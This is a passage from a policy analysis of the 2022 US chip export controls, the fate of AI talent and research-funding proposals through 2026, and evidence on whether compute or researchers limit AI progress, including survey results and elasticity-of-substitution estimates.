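Buchanan also said that people did not have to believe in AGI to support the controls. He and his colleagues had justified them by citing nuclear weapons and "cryptologic modeling", and he maintained that everything in that justification was true. He described the CHIPS Act as a supply chain policy that would make sense even to someone who expected little from AI. He credited Chhabra and Khan with much of the work on that law too, so the same officials could support chip policies for quite different reasons.

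### A military rule or a bet on scaling

BIS may have been extending a long campaign against Chinese military computing, with people reading larger ambitions into the rule after ChatGPT. Alternatively, a few officials may have expected AI to keep improving with more compute, wanted China to have less compute, and defended the policy on military grounds that other agencies already accepted.

The military reading accounts well for the supercomputer provisions and the 28 listed organisations, and it fits some of the gaps in the rule. Rasser and Wolf pointed out that Chinese customers could still rent advanced computing from data centers abroad, unless the provider knew the service was specifically for weapons of mass destruction. A government that mainly wanted to keep Chinese developers from training large models would have had good reason to close this gap, although it may have lacked a ready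 legal tool.

The military reading does less well with the chip threshold. Scientists usually run nuclear simulations at 64-bit precision, at which an A100 performs up to 19.5 trillion operations per second. Its processing score at that precision is:

19.5 × 64 = 1,248

This is only about a quarter of the limit of 4,800. The A100, on which BIS based the limit, exceeds it only at the lower precisions that AI developers use, so BIS was evidently concerned about AI as well as simulation. That doesn't prove BIS was thinking about AGI, or even language models, because several of the military uses in the preamble also involve AI.

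The scaling reading explains why the chip controls covered every Chinese company, including those with no known connection to the army, and why BIS looked at how fast chips exchange data. It also fits the plan to keep the threshold constant, because if capability depends on compute, a gap in computing power that grows every year should lead to a growing gap in AI. But the rule also restricted equipment for making advanced flash memory, which was not the main obstacle to training a large model. Sullivan's speech explains that restriction better, because he wanted the largest possible lead in memory chips as well as logic chips.

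People could support the rule without expecting scaling to continue. Rasser and Wolf argued that the United States should use its leverage early, because researchers were looking for methods that needed less data and computing power, and that leverage would shrink if they succeeded. They were answering the objection that the United States should wait, since the compute needed for the largest training runs was doubling about every ten months and a later cutoff would hurt China more. Someone who believed in the scaling assumption could also favour immediate controls, to start widening the gap with China.

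Some outsiders saw the importance of AI to the policy before ChatGPT was released, so their readings weren't products of hindsight. In October 2022 Allen wrote that the administration evidently believed "the hype" about AI's potential to transform national security, and described the rule as an attempt to strangle large parts of China's technology industry "with an intent to kill". An early forum post, *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, raised the question of how the controls would affect the risk of a global catastrophe, including from AI. Allen had no record of the administration's discussions, however, and was inferring its beliefs from its actions.

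Others suspected an economic or political motive. The Cato Institute asked whether the timing had more to do with the coming midterm elections, or with encouraging companies to make chips in the United States. Wolf found nothing in the rule to suggest a purely economic purpose. The controls also cost American companies some of their Chinese sales, which makes it less likely that the rule was meant to help them. But in his speech Sullivan treated technological leadership as a source of prosperity as well as military strength, so economic considerations probably played some part.

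Buchanan's account is the most direct support for the scaling reading, but he gave it three years after the rule, when the importance of computing power was widely accepted. Officials whose judgments proved right are more likely to be invited to talk about them, and may remember their reasoning as clearer than it was. He also disclosed that he advises Anthropic, which was founded by several people who co-wrote the 2020 scaling paper. Chhabra now works there, and in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* he said the company emphasises export controls.

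Buchanan published the argument in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020, so we don't have to rely on his memory for what he believed in 2021. Khan's work for CSET is similar evidence of his own views. Recollections are much weaker evidence of why Sullivan, Raimondo and officials at the Defense, State and Energy departments agreed to the controls. Some of them may have cared only about nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Internal memos from 2021 and 2022 would be better evidence, but the government has not published them.

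Buchanan's point about AGI does not settle what motivated the group either. He was saying that the policy could be justified without assuming AGI, but some of its supporters may still have had AGI in mind. Sullivan at least considered the possibility of AGI in 2022. According to *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, a summary of an interview with him, he organised a Situation Room exercise that year on a US-China race that included the possible arrival of AGI. The results are classified, and the exercise may have taken place after the rule.

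Most likely, a few officials who believed in scaling pressed for the controls, and a decade of concern about Chinese supercomputers gave the rest of the government a reason to agree. The threshold and Chhabra's remark are good evidence that AI was a main target by the autumn of 2022, but there is little public evidence that AGI was a reason for the rule.

### Why the executive could act alone

The officials did not need a new law because BIS already had the powers it used. It could send the August letters under a regulation that lets it require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk of military use in China and certain other countries. *Trade Matters* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, noted that BIS rarely sends such letters. They can quickly stop particular companies from selling particular products, and Chhabra said that a public rule usually follows.

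BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for the October rule. The Act includes a process for controlling "emerging and foundational" technologies, which requires the government to give notice and take public comments first. Advanced chipmaking machines would seem to qualify, and Wolf said the rule was "all about" such technologies. BIS avoided the process by controlling the machines for "regional stability", an existing category, and citing an urgent need to counter China. The Act's general exemption from ordinary rulemaking law then applied.

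Acting quickly gave companies less time to stockpile before the controls started. BIS had used this argument in 2015 to justify listing NUDT without notice, adding that organisations might also use advance warning to set up aliases. In 2022, secrecy could not fully prevent stockpiling. Allen reported that Chinese companies had expected broader controls and were already buying far more chipmaking equipment than they needed at the time.

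BIS also had precedents for controlling foreign-made goods. The first foreign direct product rule dates from 1959. The Trump administration had written one for the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, and the Biden administration had used the same method against Russia. BIS could control chips from Taiwan by adapting a type of rule that its lawyers and many exporters already knew.

Even with the law in place, the White House still had other departments and foreign governments to persuade. Wolf said that BIS publishes nothing until at least the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments have cleared it, which helps explain why Buchanan's group needed more than a year. The administration had also been discussing equipment controls with the Dutch and Japanese governments since Biden took office. It went ahead without an agreement, although Rasser and Wolf estimated that companies in those countries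 could produce substitutes for some of the restricted American machines within months.

Congress had much more control over talent and research funding, which Sullivan listed as priorities before technology protection. The CHIPS and Science Act had authorised a large increase in basic research, but Sullivan pointed out that Congress still had to fund it. On immigration, the administration had issued guidance letting some people with advanced degrees in critical fields apply for a green card without an employer sponsor. Sullivan called attracting foreign talent "America's superpower" and said the government needed to do more. Chhabra told the Brookings audience that broader reform would require Congress.

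## What became of the talent and research proposals after 2021

In the summer of 2022, Congress had a chance to enact much of NSCAI's talent agenda together with its plans for chip factories. The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed on August 9, funded the factories and authorized more money for research, but the research money depended on later budgets, and the proposal to change the green card caps failed. BIS released its chip controls two months later, so they can't have caused these setbacks.

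| What NSCAI proposed in 2021 | Who had to act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Service Academy | Congress | Congress created a scholarship program with a similar name |
| National Reserve Digital Corps | Congress | A House bill failed; Trump ordered work on an AI reserve in 2026 |
| Second National Defense Education Act | Congress | Not enacted |
| Green cards for foreign STEM doctorates | Congress | Passed the House in February 2022, then dropped |
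| Easier O-1 visas | Executive | New guidance in January 2022 |
| $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research by fiscal 2026 | Congress | About $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025 |
| About $35 billion for chip factories | Congress | $39 billion in August 2022 |

### The academy, the reserve and the education act

In December 2022, Congress set up a "Cyber and Digital Service Academy" in the Defense Department. It pays for students to attend existing colleges, and they must then work for the department for a period. Because it has no campus of its own, it resembles the older CyberCorps scholarships more than the accredited university NSCAI had proposed.

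In 2021, Tony Gonzales, a Republican, and Robin Kelly, a Democrat, introduced a House bill to create the reserve, but it never became law. The familiar obstacles of immigration and cost don't explain why it failed, because the bill had little to do with immigration and would have cost far less than a chip factory.

Congress did not pass a second National Defense Education Act, though it was advised again to do so in 2024. It had used the defense law for fiscal 2021 to request a National Academies study of how countries compete for scientists. The resulting report, *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment*, recommended a law modeled on the 1958 act and a new category of green cards outside the existing caps. The study committee also found that the United States had no government-wide strategy for scientific and technical talent.

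### The green cards that Congress dropped

Support for admitting more foreign scientists was broad in 2021. *Winning the Tech Talent Competition* (Zwetsloot, 2021) described a "budding bipartisan consensus" that immigration reform was a matter of national security, though Zwetsloot added that nobody had yet acted on it. In 2020, more than 1.2 million people with approved applications were waiting for employment-based green cards. Because the law limits how many people from any one country can receive them, an Indian with a STEM doctorate and a new job offer faced a projected wait of 84 years.

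Zwetsloot also cited a survey of foreigners who had earned AI doctorates in the United States and then left. About 60 percent said immigration problems had played a part in their decision to leave. This group is fairly small, however, because most foreign graduates stay. The waiting list probably did more harm by tying people to one employer or deterring others from coming, and a survey of people who left can't measure either effect.

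In February 2022 the House passed a China competition bill that would have exempted people with STEM doctorates from the green card caps and created a visa for startup founders. The Senate's version had neither provision. Charles Grassley, the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, opposed changing immigration law in such a bill. Dozens of former national security officials asked Congress to keep the exemption, but the negotiators needed Republican votes in the Senate and left it out.

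The executive branch had more success with changes it could make alone. Zwetsloot had suggested broadening the O-1 visa and granting more "national interest waivers", which let a skilled worker apply for a green card without an employer's sponsorship. The administration issued guidance on both three months later. But waivers don't increase the number of green cards, so an Indian engineer who gets one still has to wait, though changing jobs in the meantime is easier.

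### Money authorised and money appropriated

Congress funds research in two steps. An authorisation sets out how much it intends to spend, and an appropriation provides the money, usually a year at a time. The CHIPS and Science Act did both for chip factories, so the Commerce Department had several years of subsidies available from the start. For most of the research, the act only authorised the spending and left the appropriations to later budgets.

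The Act authorised $81 billion over five years for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science.

| Fiscal year | Authorised for NSF | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $11.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| 2024 | $15.6 billion | $9.1 billion |
| 2025 | $16.7 billion | $9.1 billion |
| 2026 | $17.8 billion | $8.8 billion |

Over these four years NSF received about $37 billion of the intended $62 billion. Its budget also shrank over the period, even before adjusting for inflation. Part of the reason was a dispute over the federal debt, which Congress and the White House settled in June 2023 by capping most annual spending for two years. NSF had to compete for money under that cap with other programs, including housing and national parks. The cap didn't affect the factory subsidies because Congress had already appropriated the money for them.

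NSCAI's proposed National Technology Foundation, which was to spend $20 billion a year, shrank similarly. Congress wrote into law a technology directorate within NSF rather than a new agency, and authorised $20 billion for the directorate over five years. It has received well under $1 billion a year.

When Sullivan introduced Biden's national security memorandum on AI in October 2024, he complained that Congress still had not appropriated money for the science part of the CHIPS and Science Act. Non-defense research funding had declined significantly that year, he said, while China was increasing its science and technology budget by 10 percent a year.

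### Hiring and the 2024 memorandum

The White House remained interested in talent after the chip controls. Ben Buchanan, who had pushed for the controls, moved to a job with more influence over domestic agencies and made hiring a priority. He told ChinaTalk that the government had hired "probably more than a thousand people" in 2023 and 2024 to build its capacity for AI policy. This is a rough figure from memory, and he had an interest in the program's success. In mid-2024 the White House had counted a little over 200 hires through its official AI talent drive, so he was presumably including later recruits and a wider range of jobs. Either way, the government was recruiting more people with AI skills than when NSCAI wrote its report.

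The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the fullest statement of the Biden administration's position. In it, Biden named "technical talent and computational power" together as key drivers of AI progress and made it a national security priority to help highly skilled foreigners enter and work in the country legally. He directed the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security to use every legal power they had to bring in people with expertise in AI and chips. He also directed other officials to look for ways to speed up visas for people working with sensitive technologies, partly by reducing the number of cases that trigger an extra security review.

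Biden also wanted agencies to hire more technologists. Government Executive (2024) reported that he told them to use the fast-track hiring powers they already had and to consider scholarships that required government service.

The memorandum created no green cards or scholarships because it could only direct agencies to use existing powers. Sullivan asked Congress in the same speech to give more green cards to STEM graduates. The memorandum also came so late that the 90-day deadline for officials to meet about visa processing fell on January 22, 2025, two days after Biden left office.

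### The Council of Economic Advisers' figures

Biden had also ordered a study of the AI labor market. The Council of Economic Advisers finished it in January 2025, and it gave the government a better measure of the shortage than NSCAI's comparison of open jobs with a single year's graduates. The resulting *AI Talent Report* counts 154 of 2,320 fields of study as relevant to AI, because very few people have a degree in AI itself. American universities awarded 205 doctorates under that name in 2022, compared with 1,484 in computer science.

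| | Average growth per year, 2015 to 2022 |
|---|---|
| Job postings for AI software skills | 31.7 percent |
| Bachelor's degrees relevant to AI software | 8.2 percent |
| Master's degrees relevant to AI software | 8.5 percent |
| Doctorates relevant to AI software | 2.9 percent |

Demand seems to have grown much faster than supply, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Growth of 31.7 percent a year for seven years would multiply postings almost sevenfold, but the economists also found that postings in 2023 were only about 3.6 times their 2015 level. Both figures can be right only if postings fell by nearly half in 2023, or if the yearly average is a simple mean of growth rates that varied widely, which exaggerates growth.

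Job postings are also hard to compare with degrees, because one company may advertise the same job several times, and physicists and programmers can move into AI without a new degree. The economists noted that OpenAI had hired researchers straight out of high school. They acknowledged that they could compare only how fast jobs and graduates were growing, not the number of each.

The figures on foreign students are more reliable because they come from university records. Noncitizens earned 59 percent of AI-relevant doctorates in 2022 but only 11 percent of bachelor's degrees, although the report's own summary puts the doctoral share at "nearly half". A policy that makes it harder for foreigners to study or stay therefore affects the supply of researchers much more than the supply of ordinary programmers. Federal and state budgets also affect the supply of researchers, because public universities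 awarded 71 percent of the doctorates.

China was producing more bachelor's and doctoral graduates than the United States, and its numbers were growing faster. The United States still had more of the top researchers. The economists estimated that labor made up 29 to 49 percent of costs at companies training the most advanced models, a sign that they valued people even as they bought chips on a huge scale.

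### The $100,000 visa fee

Until 2025, the government had mostly failed to expand skilled immigration. On September 19, 2025, President Trump moved to restrict it by imposing a one-time $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions. He said he did so because companies were using the visa to replace Americans with cheaper foreign workers.

The fee was narrower than it first appeared. It applied to workers coming from abroad, and the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that a later clarification exempted students and visitors already in the country. An AI company could still hire a foreign graduate of an American doctoral program without paying it. By mid-February 2026, about 70 employers had paid the fee, for 85 applications. It is too early to judge the effect from these figures, because companies file most of their petitions from April onward.

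Courts have disagreed about whether the $100,000 H-1B fee is legal. In December 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C., upheld it under the president's broad power to restrict the entry of foreigners, ruling against the US Chamber of Commerce and an association of research universities. On June 8, 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin in Boston ruled for 20 states that had sued, finding that the fee was an unlawful tax (Maurer 2026, *Federal Court Strikes Down $100K H-1B Fee*).

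According to the University of Michigan International Center (2026), the government could charge the fee again from June 12 while an appeals court considered a request to suspend Sorokin's ruling. The court refused the request on July 24. The law firm Ogletree explains that the refusal left the fee unenforceable during the appeal, and that the dispute could reach the Supreme Court. Pavithran (2026) reported in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* that Trump had extended the order, which was due to expire in September.

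The administration is also trying to impose a fee by regulation. In late August the Department of Homeland Security proposed charging $103,265 for every H-1B petition under the annual cap. L'Orient Today reported that the rule would make the fee permanent and could be final by the end of 2026. The department expects it to raise $8.8 billion a year, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS issues proposed rule imposing $103k fee on cap-subject H-1B petitions* (2026). That estimate assumes that employers would go on filling the whole cap:

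85,000 visas × $103,265 ≈ $8.8 billion

The proposed fee would affect AI companies more than the first one, because it would cover petitions for foreign graduates already in the United States. Universities and nonprofit research institutes are outside the cap and would not pay. A large AI company could easily afford $103,265 for a top researcher, but a start-up with a few employees might not.

The court cases also show that the executive has much more freedom over chip controls than over visas. Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies* reports that a California judge threw out the policies implementing the first fee because the agencies had not followed the Administrative Procedure Act. BIS faced much less of this risk with the chip controls because most export control decisions are exempt from the Act.

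### Chinese students, research budgets and federal staff

Policy toward Chinese students has changed direction more than once. In 2020 Trump barred graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that supported China's military-civil fusion policy, and Biden kept the ban. Zwetsloot had advised applying it in a targeted way, because Chinese graduates were very likely to stay. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. In August, during trade negotiations with China, Trump said 600,000 Chinese students could come, more than twice the number then enrolled.

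The National Academies' committee warned about a less visible harm of this kind of policy, describing lingering fear among researchers after the China Initiative, a Justice Department program against Chinese espionage that ended in 2022. The committee wanted officials to assess the risk of each project instead of judging researchers by nationality or field.

Congress and the White House have also clashed over research budgets. For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by 57 percent, to $3.9 billion, while keeping the agency's AI spending roughly level. Congress refused and gave NSF about $8.8 billion. The uncertainty still affected students. In spring 2025 NSF offered 1,000 new graduate fellowships, half the usual number, and later added 500. NSCAI had proposed funding 5,000 additional doctoral students over five years.

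Federal agencies also lost some of the technologists they had recruited. In early 2025 the administration dismissed thousands of probationary employees, many of them recent hires. It then closed 18F, a group of software developers who helped other agencies build and buy technology. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he was also worried by the firing of Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, whom he called one of the best civil servants he had worked with. Buchanan blamed the firing on the activist Laura Loomer. There is no good public count of how many of the AI specialists hired in 2023 and 2024 have left.

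The administration soon began recruiting again, launching the US Tech Force in December 2025 to hire about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. In June 2026 Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told agencies to use special hiring and pay powers for AI specialists, create a training curriculum and begin setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of outside experts, similar to the reserve NSCAI proposed in 2021. The new memorandum omits Biden's language about attracting foreign scientists and has no provisions on visas.

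*America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that the reserve has no money of its own and no law behind it, so the next president could abolish it. ARI wants Congress to create a reserve of experts who already have security clearances, and to let agencies pay AI specialists more than the normal federal limits. Lawmakers had included smaller measures in drafts of the fiscal 2027 defense bill, such as a trial of the Tech Force in the Pentagon and a requirement that purchasing officials show they understand AI. ARI has an interest in describing the problem as unsolved, but the proposals suggest that Congress and the White House also see it that way. NSCAI had wanted the government to be "AI-ready by 2025", but in 2026 Congress and the White House were still trying to find the people needed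 for that.

### Why Congress paid for factories and not for people

Limits on what the executive can do without Congress explain much of the difference between talent policy and chip controls. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), an annotated copy of Biden's memorandum, Vivek Chilukuri gave this as the reason an administration often finds restrictions easier than promotion. The O-1 guidance and the hiring in 2023 and 2024 fit this explanation, since neither needed a new law. But the need for Congress can't be the whole explanation, because the factory subsidies did require a new law, and Congress provided more than NSCAI had asked for.

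Immigration politics best explains why the green card exemption failed. The House passed it, but negotiators dropped it when they had to win over senators who did not want immigration in the bill. Constanza Vidal Bustamante, another CNAS researcher, called Biden's emphasis on foreign talent a bold step in an election season and expected opposition from both parties. But immigration politics can't explain why Congress neglected scholarships for Americans or gave NSF much less than it had authorised.

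For scholarships and research, the slow and scattered returns are a more likely cause. A chip factory has a known location, an owner that lobbies for it and a date when construction starts, and voters had seen during the pandemic chip shortage why such factories mattered. A doctoral fellowship produces results years later, perhaps in another state, and few people would notice if Congress did not fund it. The 2023 spending caps made this worse because research had to compete for money every year. The evidence is circumstantial, since members of Congress rarely have to explain why they did not vote on something.

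High industry salaries mainly affect the government's own workforce. ARI argues that no recruiting program can reach its full potential while federal pay is so far below what AI companies offer. That is probably true for people who can train the most advanced models, but less so for the much larger number who can buy, test or use AI systems. Buchanan's hiring suggests that many of them will accept a government salary. Competition from industry also doesn't explain why Congress didn't create the academy, because it was meant to reach students before companies did.

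Finally, there is little sign that officials stopped believing that talent mattered once they had read the scaling papers. The people most convinced that computing power was central still asked for more immigration and hiring, and Sullivan said in 2024 that improving America's position in AI "starts with people". Buchanan argued that a lead in computing power only provides time, and that the government gets "zero points" if it does not use that time to bring AI into its own work. The new belief about compute helps explain why the chip controls became so ambitious, but it had little to do with why the talent proposals lacked votes.

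Chips may have drawn attention away from talent, since the same few White House officials worked on the CHIPS Act and the export controls. But Grassley objected to immigration, and more time from those officials would probably not have changed his mind. The restrictions since 2025 have a different cause. Trump justified the visa fee as protection for American workers, an argument that would apply equally if AI depended entirely on talent.

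## Whether people or computing power limit AI research more

How much the failure of the talent proposals hurt the United States depends partly on whether AI research is short of people or short of chips. CSET surveyed American AI researchers on this question in June and July 2022, before the export rule, and published the results in April 2023 as *The Main Resource Is the Human*. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) described the survey for an academic AI conference in *Resource Democratization*.

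### What researchers told CSET

CSET collected email addresses for 27,172 people at US institutions who had published in one of 20 leading AI journals or conferences between 2016 and 2021. Because researchers in industry publish less, it added 3,894 people from LinkedIn who had AI job titles or did technical work at AI start-ups. Across both groups, 410 people completed the questionnaire and 123 answered part of it. CSET's 2023 report lists more than 400 respondents, which matches the number of completed questionnaires. Gelles and colleagues list more than 500 because they also count the partial ones. About two-thirds of those who completed the questionnaire worked in universities and 29 percent in industry.

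If every address received an invitation, the response rate was only 1.7 percent. Micah Musser, the lead author of the 2023 report, defended the survey at a May 2023 event, *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI?*. He said that many of the addresses were probably out of date, and that the number of responses mattered more than the rate. With 410 responses, random error is about five percentage points either way. But a large number of responses can't correct for differences between the people who answered and those who did not. Adding 47 responses that CSET gathered through networks of contacts did not change the core results.

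CSET asked respondents about the project that had contributed most to their field in the previous five years. Ninety percent rated specialized knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data. But nearly every project needs skilled people, so the 90 percent figure doesn't show that they were scarce.

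A better question was what respondents would spend the extra money on first if their current project's budget doubled. About 52 percent would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. Roughly a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

Respondents also said that they rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. They reported revising projects about as often for lack of compute as for lack of researchers. In the previous two years, 76 percent had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute, but 43 percent had never rejected one for that reason.

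CSET then asked what had driven AI progress in the past decade and what would drive it in the next.

| Factor | Strongly agreed it drove the past decade | Strongly agreed it would drive the next |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59 percent | 40 percent |
| More or better data | 47 percent | 44 percent |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| More researchers in the field | 32 percent | 35 percent |
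| Better algorithms | 31 percent | 53 percent |

The respondents' answers may reflect their hopes as well as their predictions. In a passage that Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race* quotes, CSET warned that researchers tend to find progress through compute alone less interesting than progress that needs their own ideas. The table is also less favorable to talent policy than the rest of the survey, because "more researchers in the field" came last for the next decade. Someone who wants to hire a good engineer may still doubt that the field needs more people. The low ranking fits better with efforts to attract particular experts than with NSCAI's 25,000 undergraduate scholarships.

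University researchers paid less for compute than industry researchers but reported similar GPU-hours. An hour on an A100 provides about two and a half times as many 16-bit operations as an hour on the older V100, so the two groups could have used very different amounts of compute. Still, when academics gave their reasons for considering a move to industry, 70 percent cited pay and 35 percent cited better computing resources.

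Heavy users of compute were the exception. The more GPU-hours respondents had used, the more they worried that a shortage of compute would limit their future work, and heavy academic users worried most. Heavy users were also more likely to have changed their plans because they lacked compute.

Gelles and Kinoshita suggested in AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024) that academics with little compute were less concerned than outsiders expected because they had already chosen subfields and projects that didn't need much. If that is right, the survey understates how much compute limits research. For example, a student who gave up on language models because the university had too few GPUs, and now works happily on something smaller, would not report a shortage.

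CSET concluded that compute is not an "all-purpose lever", because providing it at home or restricting it abroad could affect some kinds of AI research more than others. It therefore argued that the government should combine such measures with policies on talent.

### The average researcher and the frontier laboratory

The most serious reply to the survey is that its results, even if all correct, matter little for chip controls. The moderator of the May 2023 event suggested that language models were the biggest breakthrough in AI and also needed the most compute. A government that wanted to keep its lead should therefore care about the people building them, however few they were. The October 2022 rule set its threshold for the chips used in large clusters. The limits on a robotics professor with a few GPUs are poor evidence of the limits on OpenAI or a Chinese company trying to match it.

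Gelles and colleagues largely concede the point, writing that compute does limit progress on large "foundation models", the general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses, but that this affects only a small minority of researchers. In The Hill's *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, Musser called such models "important but anomalous". He pointed out that language models made up about three-quarters of the 25 most recent notable models with known compute, although a much smaller share of AI researchers work on them. But the export rule was aimed at these large models.

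At the CSET event, Musser answered that language models might matter less to China, which had moved quickly to regulate them and relied more on manufacturing. That answer now looks weak. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked a model from the Chinese company Z.ai first on its cybersecurity index among models that anyone can download, only six to seven months behind the leading closed models. Musser also said that the government usually funds many kinds of basic research because it can't tell in advance which will prove valuable. That is a good argument about grants to American universities, but it doesn't help an official decide which chips China may buy.

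The survey also doesn't measure how export controls would affect researchers, because CSET asked Americans how they would use a larger budget, not how they would manage with a tenth of their chips. Researchers who have enough compute to put hiring first could still be badly hurt by losing most of that compute. The results are more useful for judging the plan for a National AI Research Resource, which would have spent $2.25 billion largely on the belief that American researchers lacked compute.

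Musser had some evidence that officials liked the compute argument partly because it was convenient. He said he had summarized the survey for people involved in policymaking by telling them to pay more attention to talent, especially immigration, and they had replied, "I can't tell my boss that." The officials are anonymous, but the green card exemption had failed in Congress for much the same reason.

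### How far researchers can replace chips

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily a laboratory can replace researchers with compute, or compute with researchers. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory minimizing its costs will use σ percent more compute per researcher. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and a laboratory can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and more of one is of little use without more of the other.

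The usual formula is:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

- F is the total research effort that goes into finding better methods.
- K is the compute available for research.
- L is research labor.
- γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1.

At σ = 1 the formula doesn't work as written, and economists use its limit, K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Take a laboratory with K, L and F all equal to 1, and γ = 0.5. An export control then cuts its compute to a tenth. If σ is 2, its research effort falls to:

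(0.5 × √0.1 + 0.5 × √1)² ≈ 0.43

| σ | Research effort left after the cut | Researchers needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43 percent | 2.8 times as many |
| 1 | 32 percent | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | 18 percent | No number would be enough |

With σ at 2, a country with plenty of good researchers could make up for much of the shortage, but with σ at 0.5, even an unlimited number of them would restore research effort to only 20 percent of its old level. This example covers only the search for better methods, and the laboratory would still need chips to train the final model, whatever the value of σ.

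### Why the estimates disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. They wanted to know whether AI systems doing research could speed up AI progress even if the supply of chips stayed the same. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

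In Whitfill and Wu's baseline version, σ is 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. But methods that work in a small model may fail in a large one, so a laboratory may have to test them at close to full size. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version that replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, meaning its research compute divided by its training compute. This version gave a σ of −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get more experiments.

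The two versions get different results from the same history because they measure the price of compute differently. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute rather than wages. The first version uses the price of computing itself, which fell sharply relative to wages, so companies were switching to the cheaper input, as they would if compute and researchers were substitutes. The second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest models grew so quickly. In that version, companies were spending a growing share on the input that was becoming more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

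We have some reason to prefer the second version. Taking the size of training runs into account changed the result, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, also found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and test.

But the data for the second version are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute for experiments that year and 10 percent for final training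 runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed the same for ten years, but it may not have.

The baseline estimate isn't very stable either. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, although an estimate below 1 implies that researchers and compute are complements rather than substitutes.

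Others avoid estimating σ by assuming it equals 1. Each input's weight is then its share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put the compute share at about two-thirds for OpenAI, so doubling the number of researchers would raise research effort by 26 percent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives labor a weight of 70 percent, based on research spending across the economy, so the same doubling would raise research effort by 62 percent. The OpenAI figure is more relevant to chip controls, but it rests on guesses about a private company's budget.

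Even if compute and labor are complements, the possible speedup in software progress depends heavily on the exact elasticity of substitution between them (σ). In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a σ of about 0.83 would let an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers speed up progress about 30 times before a lack of compute stopped further gains. With a σ of 0.5, as in the example above, the limit would be two times.

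Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote the newer paper, so they presumably agree. The best test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, but it would be expensive. A cheaper test is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. This resembles CSET's question about a doubled budget, but it would go to the people who run the laboratories that chip controls concern.

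### What the laboratories are paying for

In 2025, AI companies competed for a few researchers with pay offers far above normal salaries in the industry. This looks like evidence that talent is the scarcer input, but the companies' spending on chips helps to explain it. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's bill for computing came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, which is a rate of about $40 billion a year. A researcher who found a way to get 1 percent more out of that compute would be worth:

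$40 billion × 0.01 = $400 million a year

The real figure would be lower, because much of the compute serves customers. But the calculation shows how a large stock of chips raises the value of the people who decide how to use them. The pay offers are evidence that a few people are very hard to replace, but much weaker evidence on whether the country needs thousands more AI graduates.

Laboratories are also using chips to do some of the researchers' work. AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own, now write code and run experiments. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart of the median researcher's spending on coding agents, which rose from close to nothing in February 2026 to about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day by late August. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, comparable to a professional salary. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing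 through $7,000 in AI tokens* reported that some researchers used more than $7,000 worth a day. Epoch AI found that this spending had recently been doubling about every month, but it values the usage at OpenAI's customer prices, which may be well above the company's own costs.

Spending shows how much researchers use agents, not how much the agents achieve. Cunningham and colleagues cite surveys in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and an Anthropic report that put the figure at about 4. People are not very good at judging their own productivity.

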